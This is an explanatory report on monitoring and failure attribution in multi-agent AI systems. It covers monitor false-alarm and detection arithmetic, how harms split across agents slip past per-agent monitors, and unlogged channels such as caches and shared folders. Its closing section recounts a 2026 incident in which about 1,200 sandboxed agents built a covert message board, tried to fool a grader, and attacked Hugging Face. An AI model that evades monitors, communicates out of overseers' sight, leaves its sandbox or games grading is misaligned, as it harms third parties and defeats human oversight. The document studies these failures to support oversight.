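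*From Spark to Fire* reports experiments in which errors quickly reached nearly all agents in groups that communicated through a hub, but spread more slowly in decentralised groups. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, whose centralised teams amplified errors the least. The likely explanation is that their orchestrator checked the workers' answers before using them. If a hub only passes messages on, an error that reaches it can quickly reach everyone. At the invoice company, the list of suppliers' bank accounts is a hub of this kind. If a false account gets onto the list, every payer will use it, even though each is doing its own job correctly.

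### Can a monitor read the messages?

Supporters of divided systems can reply that group behaviour is visible. Agents have to communicate to influence each other, and a company can record their messages, whereas a single model may develop a harmful tendency hidden in its billions of weights. The naming game partly supports this, because Flint Ashery and colleagues had a complete record of what each agent played, so they could see the bias appear and trace it to particular memories.

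But the record helped because choices were counted across the whole group. An agent that plays M looks normal on its own. The invoice company's three payers didn't exchange messages, and their payments affected each other only by adding up, so a monitor that read every message between agents would have missed the $12,000. The company needs a record of actions as well as messages, and a way to combine them.

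A monitor also has to be able to read the agents' messages. Reid and colleagues, like Hyland and colleagues, worry about hidden messages and private codes. Developers might also give up readable messages on purpose, because writing and reading text is slow and takes a lot of compute. Kim and colleagues mention attempts to let models share their internal activations directly. If that works well, teams could need less compute, but the messages that a monitor relies on could disappear.

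Even readable messages help only someone who knows what to look for. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a group could gain general abilities without anyone noticing, because there would be no single system to test. They suggest watching for tasks that the group regularly completes but no member can do alone, and for subgroups that keep exchanging large amounts of information. These signs are sensible but will raise many false alarms, since people usually create teams of agents to do what one agent can't.

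The reply mostly holds for the invoice company's own agents, because they exchange short forms through channels that the company built, and the company can delay payments while it compares the logs. It doesn't hold for exchanges that the company has no record of. If two suppliers' agents agree to raise their prices together, the company receives two slightly higher invoices but doesn't see the messages between the agents.

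## How the number of agents changes the monitoring task

A secret deal takes at least two agents, so a company that worries about one might begin by counting pairs. Each of *n* agents can pair up with *n* − 1 others, and counting this way includes every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The invoice assistant has five agents, counting the orchestrator, which form 10 pairs. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). A group of 1,200 has 240 times as many agents as the invoice assistant, but it has 719,400 pairs, about 72,000 times as many.

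### Pairs, trios and states

A monitor has to read the messages that agents actually send, which here came to about 58 per agent. Unused channels add almost no work, and if each of the 70,000 messages went to a single recipient, they used at most about a tenth of the pairs. The number of pairs matters more before the system runs, when someone has to decide which agents may communicate and make sure that the others can't.

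Some harms require three agents, like the fraud built from three innocent requests. Five agents can form 10 different trios, while 1,200 can form about 287 million. A monitor can't study them all, so it needs a basis for choosing which to check first. For example, it could start with agents that looked up the same supplier on the same day.

The number of joint states grows faster still. If each agent can be in one of *m* states, *n* agents together can be in

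$$m^n$$

Suppose each of the five invoice agents can be idle, working, waiting or stuck. They then have 4⁵ = 1,024 joint states, which is few enough to test them all. For 1,200 agents with only two states each, the number of joint states has 362 digits, which is far too many to test.

A single agent is no easier to test, although the number of joint states is sometimes used as an argument against dividing a system. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of just 100 tokens, which is far more than the number of joint states of the 1,200 agents. Nobody can test either system completely. Dividing a system can even make testing easier. If the five invoice agents didn't affect each other at all, testers could check each agent's four states separately, which would take only 20 tests. Herbert Simon's nearly decomposable systems come close to this independence.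 Monitoring is also easier than testing, because a monitor only has to judge the states that occur.

### Sending every message through a hub

Designers can avoid most of the links between agents by sending all messages through a hub. A system of 1,200 agents then needs only 1,200 links, one for each agent. The monitor can record every message in one place, and the hub can hold back a suspicious message until someone has checked it. But any agent can still influence any other through the hub, so the hub doesn't reduce the number of possible deals between agents.

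A hub can also become a bottleneck. OpenAI's mathematician agents sent 2.7 million messages in about 88 hours. A program in the hub that checked them one at a time, at two seconds each, would have needed 62 days. Eighteen such programs could have kept up, but each would have checked only a fraction of the messages. The monitor would then be a divided system too, and its parts would have to share their findings.

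The hub is also a single point of failure. If it stops, all the agents lose contact with each other, and an attacker who takes it over can change both the messages and the record of them.

In a peer-to-peer structure, agents send messages directly to each other, so there is no central hub that can fail. The company has to collect records from both ends of every link, which is more work but provides a check that a hub doesn't. If the sender logged a message and the receiver didn't, that is a sign that something is wrong. The check fails if both agents have a reason to leave the message out.

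Designers can also use several hubs. If 12 hubs each serve 100 agents and connect to all the other hubs, 1,200 agents need 1,266 links, and the failure of one hub cuts off only 100 agents. The invoice company doesn't need any of this, because it sends a few forms a minute and one ordinary program can check and record them.

### False alarms from honest agents

Suppose a monitor has a false alarm rate of 1% and reads 1,200 runs, all of them harmless. It will raise 12 alarms on average. The chance that it raises none is

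$$0.99^{1200} \approx 0.000006$$

or about 1 in 170,000. If the company's rule is to stop the whole group whenever the monitor flags any agent, it will stop practically every time. To stop a harmless group only 1% of the time, it would need a monitor that flags about one harmless run in 120,000. A monitor that strict would probably miss a lot of real harm.

This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but with parallel copies they often won't be. If a supplier changes its invoice layout and the new layout confuses the monitor, the monitor may flag every copy that handles one of those invoices. The average can still be 12, but the company would get many quiet days and then a day with hundreds of alarms.

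Some monitors already have false-positive rates well below 1%. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for AI models, reports that Anthropic's newer classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But an agent's run can contain many queries. If a run has 100 and the errors are independent, a monitor with that error rate would wrongly flag at least one query in 4.9% of harmless runs, or about 59 in 1,200.

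OpenAI's figures for its own coding agents are also encouraging. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of the agents' runs over five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts that went to staff. Many of those came from employees testing the monitor. By comparison, a 1% false alarm rate would have produced 100,000 alarms from ten million runs. OpenAI adds that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. That is good evidence that it catches the kinds of misbehaviour employees notice, but they may not notice a harm that is split between several agents.

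### Harm divided among many agents

More agents can also help the monitor, because each participant is another chance to catch the plan. Suppose *k* agents take part in a harm and the monitor catches each of them independently with probability *d*. It then catches at least one with probability

$$1-(1-d)^k$$

With 20 participants and *d* = 5%, this is 64%. With *d* = 1%, it is only 18%.

The result depends on how quickly the evidence in each trace shrinks as the agents divide the work. The next table compares three possibilities for a monitor that catches a lone agent half the time.

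| Agents taking part | *d* = 0.5/√*k* (shrinks slowly) | *d* = 0.5/*k* (shrinks in proportion) | *d* = 0.5/*k*² (shrinks quickly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 72% | 41% | 10% |
| 20 | 91% | 40% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 39% | 0.5% |

If evidence shrinks slowly, monitors will almost surely detect a large conspiracy. Evidence probably shrinks slowly when every participant has to do something forbidden, such as opening a mailbox outside its role. It shrinks quickly when an action is suspicious only in combination with others, as in the bank-account fraud. In *Multi-Agent AI Control* (2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Makins, Angelini and colleagues found that monitoring agents one at a time becomes less likely to catch even one attacker as more attackers coordinate.

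The 18% overstates how useful the monitor is if its false alarm rate is also 1%. It would flag at least one of any 20 harmless runs with the same probability, so its alarms would contain no information about the harm. At *d* = 5%, the alarms contain some information, but it is hard to use. If 20 of 1,200 agents take part, the monitor raises about one true alarm and 12 false ones. Someone investigating the true alarm would see only a twentieth of the plan, which may look as innocent as the 12 harmless runs.

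The formula also assumes that the monitor's misses are independent. If all 20 agents are copies that use the same trick, a monitor that fails to recognise the trick in one agent will probably miss it in all 20. In the extreme case, the chance of catching at least one agent is no higher than *d*.

### Channels that are missing from the map

These counts all start from a map of which agents can communicate with each other. The invoice company's map has seven links. Three connect the reader, the matcher, the approver and the payer, which pass forms along in a row, and four connect the orchestrator to each of them. Three of the ten possible pairs, including the reader and the payer, have no link. An unobserved channel, such as an unlogged folder that all five agents can use, would connect all ten pairs.

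Agents can affect each other without writing messages. Many systems have a cache, which stores recent results so that agents don't have to look them up again. If the cache keeps an out-of-date order amount, every agent that asks for that order gets the same wrong figure. A monitor that compares the agents' answers would find that they agree, and might take this as a sign that they are right.

Agents can also influence each other through markets. Two suppliers' agents can each track the other's price and raise their own in response. Both prices may rise although the agents never exchange messages, so even a complete message log would not show this influence.

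The company can look for missing channels by listing everything that one agent can change and another can read. This would find the folder and the cache, but it is less likely to find a channel that nobody thinks of as a way to communicate. CyberScoop reports that the message board in the Hugging Face case grew out of notes that agents left in a store for software files. A map of the channels can also go out of date within days. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI cleared the board and the agents rebuilt it two days later by a different route.

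Chetan Arora, a computer scientist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that current monitors are especially likely to miss agents that use a permitted tool for an unintended purpose. He also expects them to miss slow, persistent attempts that are never dramatic enough to raise an alarm. Even when a company knows about a channel, someone else may hold the record. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank that wants to log everything its agents do when they sign up a new client, but the data is spread across several organisations that don't share it.

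### What logging and review cost

Published figures for monitoring overhead mostly come from checks on single exchanges. The 23% overhead that Srikumar and Nguyen report comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), and *Exstill* gives the exact figure as 23.7%. Anthropic estimated it by sampling 1,000 exchanges from real traffic, counting the tokens that the classifiers would read and write, and assuming an efficient setup. The later figure of about 1% is also Anthropic's estimate, for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

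The difference adds up when people run many agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. A monitoring overhead of 23.7% would add $569 a day for that researcher, while 1% would add $24. Neither percentage includes comparing agents with each other, so both are probably too low for a monitor that covers the whole system. OpenAI checks Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools, and *Exstill* reports that the company considers the computing cost significant.

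*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces two-stage checks like Anthropic's to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, whose first stage used little computation to discard nearly everything that was clearly not the object. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a version with four automated layers. The first layer is a set of probes, small classifiers that run on the model's activations. An AI reviewer then reads the recent reasoning and tool use, and if it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. The fourth layer investigates further, after which the case can go to a person.

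Such a design saves the most money when the cheap layer is good at recognising harmless activity, but if that layer judges agents one at a time, it may pass every piece of a harm that is split among them. OpenAI partly addresses this by sending the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. If 20 agents split a harm so finely that the probes flag none of them, and OpenAI samples each agent's activity once, the reviewer has a 64% chance of seeing at least one. It would then have to recognise the harm from that one piece. For its frontier training runs and internal coding work, OpenAI skips the probes and pays for the reviewer to check all activity.

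Searching old records is also expensive. After the incidents of last summer, OpenAI began to search 50 petabytes of records for other cases in which its agents had done something they shouldn't. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which quotes the company's blog post, puts the cost at more than $500,000 a day, citing the Guardian. OpenAI wrote that one person reading 240 words a minute, without sleeping, would need about 66 million years to read that much plain English. The arithmetic is right if a word takes up six characters, including the space. But OpenAI did not claim that the records are all plain English, and The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* left out the condition that the estimate is for plain English.

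The daily cost is more informative than the figure of 66 million years. Mint's *OpenAI is going month by month through rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI expects the review to take months. If it takes 100 days, it will cost about $50 million, or a dollar per gigabyte. A gigabyte of plain English holds about 170 million words, and a dollar is very unlikely to pay for a capable model to read them all. Either most of the records aren't text, or OpenAI searches most of them in some cheaper way and may miss the subtler cases.

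Late discovery creates further problems. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it rated critical until months after they happened. A company can also search only the records it has kept, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the agents' activity logs in the Hugging Face case.

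### Why human reviewers fall behind

In mid-August, OpenAI (2026) counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in its research organisation. By October, agents did 5.7 days of work per researcher per day, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). More than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. A researcher who spent the whole day monitoring would have to follow almost six agents' work at the same time.

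People can't read everything that the largest groups of agents write. If the 2.7 million messages about the Navier–Stokes problem averaged 100 words, OpenAI would have needed about 213 people reading day and night to keep up, and each would have read less than half a percent of the conversation.

People can respond quickly when the automated layers send them very little. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model in training got onto the live internet in September. OpenAI's monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later.

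A steady stream of requests is harder to handle. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, collect research on how supervising automation affects people. Users who have to approve one step after another stop paying close attention. People also tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they agree with an answer more readily if they see it before forming their own. Experienced programmers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do.

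The problem may get worse with time. Mitchell and colleagues draw on a 1983 argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get for when they have to step in. She called this an irony of automation. At the invoice company, a clerk who has approved 500 correct payments in a row may no longer remember how to investigate a bad one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, teaching them to notice their own fatigue and making them keep up their skills. Much of their evidence comes from chatbots, coding assistants and older kinds of automation. People are unlikely to do better with groups of agents, but there is less direct evidence about those.

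Adding human reviewers at the end doesn't make up for every earlier failure. The Indian Express reports that METR lists four ways in which a monitor that checks each action can fail. The action may fall outside what the monitor looks for, the action may never reach the monitor, the monitor may not recognise it, or a human reviewer may wrongly clear it. If each failure independently has a 10% chance of happening, monitoring stops only 66% of harmful actions.

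The last of these can undo the other three. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents using the improvised message board to move through the company's network, and decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

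## Finding which agent caused a failure

OpenAI's staff traced the suspicious activity in June to a message board, but a company usually needs to identify the cause more exactly to prevent a repeat. Supporters of systems divided into small parts expect engineers to be able to trace a failure to one part and repair it.

Finding the cause of a failure is harder with agents than with ordinary software. A conventional program often stops with an error message where it fails. An agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, and the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later. Suppose the invoice company pays $4,000 for goods that never arrived, and the run's log has 40 steps. The payer sent the money at step 38, but the cause may be an order number that the reader copied wrongly at step 4.

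### The counterfactual test

The task in failure attribution is to take the full log of a failed run and name the responsible agent and the decisive step. Researchers usually define the decisive step by a counterfactual test: would the run have succeeded if the agent had got this step right? In a simplified version of the notation in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), *Z* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. Step *i* of the run τ is decisive if

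$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tilde{\tau}^{(i)})=0$$

where the τ with a tilde is the run that would have followed if someone had corrected step *i* and let the agents carry on from there.

The test doesn't single out one step when two errors cause the failure together. Suppose the reader confuses two order numbers, and the matcher doesn't notice that the order belongs to a different supplier. Correcting either mistake would have stopped the payment, so both steps pass the test. The benchmark convention is to blame the earliest decisive step, which here is the reader's. But the company might gain more from repairing the matcher, which would then catch the reader's other mistakes too.

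Suppose the reader copies the wrong amount and the approver enters the wrong supplier number. Correcting either mistake alone still leaves a wrong payment, so by definition the failure has no decisive step. The same problem arises in law when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. An investigator could try correcting two steps at a time, but 40 steps form 780 pairs.

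*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) avoids part of the problem by giving a failure several labels when several causes interact. The definition above also assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step. That is true of the invoice assistant, but not of parallel copies such as the 1,200 agents whose activity METR had to reconstruct after July.

### How well language models find the cause

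People can do this work, but slowly, so researchers have tried giving the log to a language model that acts as a judge. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2025 with Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. The judge worked in one of three ways. *BLADE* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods, uses the same three as baselines.

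In the all-at-once method, the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. It can see the outcome, but it has to find one step in a long text. In the step-by-step method, the judge reads from the beginning and stops at the first step it considers a decisive error. In binary search, the judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats the process on that half until one step remains.

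Small error rates compound in the last two methods, as they do for a monitor that checks every step. If the decisive error is at step 30, a judge that wrongly objects to 5% of good steps reaches it without a false objection only 23% of the time. Binary search needs just six decisions for a log of 64 steps, but if each decision is right 90% of the time, all six are right only 53% of the time.

In Who&When, the best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Reading everything at once worked best for finding the agent, while going step by step worked best for finding the step. The teams were often small, which made the right agent easier to guess and the 53.5% less impressive. *POIROT* (2026) gives the team sizes for 121 of the cases, and nearly all had two or three agents. Random guessing would name the right agent in about 36% of those 121 cases.

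If a 60-step log contains 20 steps from each of three agents, naming the right agent cuts the search to 20 steps. But a judge as accurate as the best one in Who&When would name the wrong agent nearly half the time, and engineers might then change an agent that had worked properly.

Zhang and colleagues used models that are now well out of date, so current models may do better. Special training also helps. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained on failures whose causes were known because its developers had planted errors or replayed runs with corrections. On Who&When, it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18.18%. Its developers report that leading reasoning models are generally less than 10% accurate, so a model can beat them by a wide margin and still be unreliable.

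Newer results are hard to rank because researchers use different rules for what counts as identifying the right step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) includes a score that accepts any answer within a fixed distance of the right step. For one debate system, *BLADE* accepts any turn by the right agent in the right round. Both rules make sense for an investigator who will read the surrounding steps anyway, but they produce higher scores than requiring an exact match.

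*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the problem is mainly benchmarks that accept only one answer. In its experiments, models that judged the same failure several times found several causes, which matched different perspectives on what had gone wrong. The argument has some merit, since two errors can combine to cause a failure. But a list of five possible causes is more likely to include the right one simply because it is longer, and the company still has to decide which agent to repair.

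Researchers can avoid some of this argument by causing the failures themselves. For *Who&When Pro*, a much larger benchmark from 2026, Liu and colleagues replayed successful runs exactly up to a certain step and planted an error there. They kept only the cases in which the error turned success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026). This gave them 12,326 failed runs with known causes, covering 18 types of error. Because each run has only one planted cause, the benchmark can't measure how well a judge handles failures caused by two errors together. Planted errors may also be easier to notice than natural ones, especially since, as Liu and colleagues observe, failures become subtler as agents improve.

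### Failures that belong to no single agent

Naming the responsible agent also assumes that an agent is responsible. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 traces from seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They sorted the failures into 14 types, which form three groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent disobeys its task description, repeats steps or doesn't know when to stop |
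| Between agents | 32.3% | An agent ignores another's input, doesn't ask for clarification, or acts against its own reasoning |
| Verification | 23.5% | The team stops too early, or checks its result badly or not at all |

The shares vary between the paper's samples, so they are only a rough guide. The middle group accounts for 32.3% of failures, but that includes 13.2 percentage points for cases where an agent's action didn't match its own reasoning. This can happen to an agent working alone, so 19.1% of failures arose between agents.

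Dividing the work didn't necessarily cause the failures in the other groups either. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* summarises Bouzenia and colleagues' study of 120 single-agent runs, which found repeated actions, incoherent reasoning and tool results the agent failed to use. A single agent can also stop too early.

The largest group of failures is hard to fix by repairing one agent. If nobody told a team of agents what counts as finishing its job, an investigator can identify the agent that was writing when time ran out, but replacing that agent won't help. The company has to change the instructions for the whole team.

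Labels for individual steps are more useful for repairs. *AgentRx* (2026) labels only the critical step of each failed run, using categories such as invented information, badly formed tool calls and misread tool results. If the label shows that the matcher misread the order database, an engineer knows which instruction or tool description to check first. These labels also work for single agents.

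### Finding errors in a single agent's trace

With a single agent, nobody has to ask which agent failed, so a fair comparison has to be about finding the step. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, collected 148 traces in which experts had marked 841 errors. Some came from a manager agent and a search agent that answered research questions together. The others came from a single agent that worked on software bugs. Five of the eight judge models could process both kinds, and they scored as follows for locating the errors:

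| Judge model | Multi-agent research traces | Single-agent coding traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.6% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.3% | 8.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0% | 0% |

The other three models couldn't fit the coding traces into their context. Identifying both the location and the type of an error was harder still. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 18.3% of errors in the research traces and 5.0% in the coding traces.

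The two sets of traces differed in much more than the number of agents, so dividing the work may not explain why the three models that did best on the research traces all did worse on the single coding agent's traces. The agents did different tasks and ran on different models, and Deshpande and colleagues gave the coding agent extra restrictions to provoke mistakes. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the coding traces are also markedly longer and contain more tool calls per task.

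Length could explain much of the gap. The coding traces averaged about 698,000 tokens and the research traces about 313,000, measured with Gemini's tokenizer. Across the benchmark, judges located errors less accurately in longer traces, with a rank correlation of −0.51 between length and accuracy. A system of many small agents might therefore be just as hard to search for errors as a single agent that produces the same amount of text.

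A proper test would give the same tasks, model and budget to a single agent and to a multi-agent system, plant equivalent errors in both, and compare how often a judge finds them. *TRAIL* doesn't do this. *Who&When Pro* contains both single-agent and multi-agent runs with errors planted by the same procedure, so it is a better starting point if researchers match the tasks and the lengths of the logs.

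The effect of length suggests that the short forms between agents could help by showing which agent's trace needs a close reading. If the forms don't show this, the investigator has to read everything, just as with a single agent. People need this shortcut too. The experts who marked the errors for *TRAIL* took 30 to 40 minutes per trace, and at that pace, reviewing the invoice company's 118 alarms a month would take about 69 hours.

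### Recording where information came from

Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, propose a format for logs that would make such shortcuts possible. Every step gets a record of who acted, what they did, what came back, where the information came from and which checks the step passed. For the $4,000 payment, the record might look like this:

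| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Step and agent | 38, payer |
| Action | Pay $4,000 to supplier 212 |
| Result | Receipt from the bank |
| Provenance | Derived from approval 87 |
| Checks | Amount within the limit: passed. Approval not used before: passed. |

This format records provenance, the origin of a piece of information, as links between numbered items, such as "approval 87 is derived from match 52". An investigator can start at the payment and follow the links back to the approval, the match, the form and the invoice. Comparing each item with the one before it takes four comparisons, and the mistake in the order number shows up when the form is compared with the invoice. Without the links, the investigator would have to match up the agents' logs by their times and wording.

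Links can be wrong too. An agent that writes its own links may name a source it never used. Ordinary software can record more reliably which items the agent received, but it can't record which of them changed the agent's decision.

Paduraru and colleagues also want to count unsupported claims that later steps rely on. If the reader agent adds "delivery confirmed" to its form without a delivery record, and the approver agent accepts the invoice because of it, the missing link to a record shows where the false claim entered the system.

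Typed handoffs, which are messages with fixed fields, make it easier to assign blame. If the order number on a form is wrong, the agent that filled in the form made the mistake. If the reader agent writes "this should be the usual order" and the matcher agent picks the wrong one, the reader was vague and the matcher didn't ask for clarification. Cemri and colleagues' categories would cover both mistakes, but choosing between them is partly subjective.

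The checks in the log come from contracts. Paduraru and colleagues distinguish contracts that a program can check on a single step from contracts that cover the whole run so far. One of their templates requires verification shortly before any action with outside effects. When a contract fails, the log shows the first step that broke it and the agent that took that step.

The step that a shared log points to isn't always the cause. When the three payers together exceed the daily limit, the log would point to the agent that paid last, although it did the same thing as the other two. If the company had never written a contract for the limit, the log wouldn't point to any agent.

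Paduraru and colleagues have not yet reported an experiment with their framework. The argument for provenance and typed handoffs is easy to follow, but it's unclear how much they would raise the accuracy figures from Who&When. Any company could measure this on its own system by planting 100 errors and counting how often the log leads to the right agent.

### Replaying a run with one change

A judge that only reads a log has to guess what would have happened after a correction, but an investigator can find out by running the system again with the correction made. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) makes the stricter claim in its title that attributing a failure requires such a rerun.

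To make a run replayable, Paduraru and colleagues would store the random seed, the results of tool calls, any documents the agents retrieved and any faults that testers introduced. The investigator first replays the run unchanged to make sure it fails again, then corrects one step, such as the order number on the form, and lets the agents continue.

Language models choose their words partly at random, and a company that rents its model may be unable to fix the seed. One successful rerun then proves little, because the run might have succeeded the second time anyway. The investigator has to compare two rates:

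$$\text{effect of step } i = P(\text{success} \mid \text{step } i \text{ corrected}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{nothing changed})$$

If the unchanged run succeeds 40% of the time and the corrected one 60%, the investigator needs about 100 reruns of each to be reasonably confident that the difference is real. If the correction raises the rate from 5% to 95%, a few reruns of each are enough.

Reruns must not repeat real actions, so a stand-in for the bank has to accept the payments. The stored results cover only what the agents looked up the first time. Once the investigator corrects the order number, the matcher will look up an order that isn't in them, so the investigator also needs a copy of the order database as it was on the day of the first run.

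Replay also works for a single agent if the company has saved the agent's context at each step. But a mistake is probably easier to correct in a divided system, where the investigator changes one field on the reader's form and the matcher starts from the corrected form. A single agent may have repeated the wrong order number throughout its reasoning, and the investigator would have to find and rewrite every passage that depends on it.

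After changing the reader's instructions, engineers can use the stored runs to retest both the old failures and the invoices that the system used to handle correctly. Paduraru and colleagues define a regression rate as the share of previously successful tasks that now fail. If 10 of 500 fail after the repair, the rate is 2%, and the repair may have replaced one problem with another. A contract between the reader and the matcher should make such failures rarer if it covers everything the matcher relies on.

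Much of this stops working when the agents have different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that some of Cemri's failure types, such as a conversation that restarts unexpectedly, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Other failures appear instead, such as agents never discovering each other's useful abilities. If a dispute with a supplier's agent ends badly, the invoice company can replay its own side against the supplier's recorded messages, but it can't learn how the supplier's agent would have answered a corrected message unless the supplier agrees to run its agent again.

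## The July 2026 incident: monitoring 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to the largest public attempt to find out what a group of agents did and why. OpenAI, which had run the agents, published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out the same day. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three took no payment from OpenAI but used free computing credits.

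### Tens of thousands of runs and one shared store

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of runs of the test, each in its own sandbox (a closed-off virtual computer) and with no permission to contact the others. It left out the classifiers that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do.

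About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were parallel copies that had all been given the same kind of job.

Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

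The sandboxes had no direct internet access, so the agents all got the software packages they needed from the same internal store. The store didn't hide one user's activity from other users. Agents that were stuck began to explore it and noticed signs of other agents. Late on 8 July, one of them left a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

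The agents' habit of looking for partners probably came from training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that some training runs include an official tool for working with other agents. OpenAI believes this taught the model to collaborate even without the tool. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, became more common over one training run that contributed to the model.

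The attack stemmed from a mistaken belief about how the agents would be graded. Agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the flags. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days on ways to fool the grader. Some thought that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold information about it, and on 11 July about 700 agents joined an attack on the company. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

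### A division of labour that nobody planned

The agent that started the main board named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget found the board, and PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes. Wijk and colleagues call the agent with the larger budget PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI removed part of its name.

PHASEONE[big] decided to delegate the work and sent other agents hundreds of assignments. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

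Some agents looked for others that had nearly used up their budgets and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' runs. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. An agent working alone has little use for such an experiment, since it can't continue once its run has crashed. This is one reason Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone.

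The agents also invented rules for sharing equipment. A file or server could have an owner, and other agents could call for a hold or a veto. When one owner had gone silent and its file had disappeared, a teammate announced a countdown and restored the file when no one vetoed this. The owner later thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and then went ahead. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

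PHASEONE[big] was not in charge of the attack. By 11 July its share of the assignments had fallen to about 5%, and other coordinators had become more active. Wijk and colleagues identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack. All of them had stopped by early on 12 July, apparently because something outside had ended their runs, and the attack then lost much of its momentum. Many ordinary members stopped at the same moment, so we can't tell from this case whether stopping a few coordinators is enough to stop a group.

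### What people noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop the runs earlier. Agents had been leaving each other notes in the store since 12 May, during training.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent use an earlier message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | OpenAI mentions no decision to stop the runs |
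| 27 June | A security tool reported that something was probing the internal network | On-call staff found the agents' board but let the run continue |
| 5 July | The store had crashed under the agents' activity, and staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it | They rebuilt the store, which also erased the board, and let the tests resume on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
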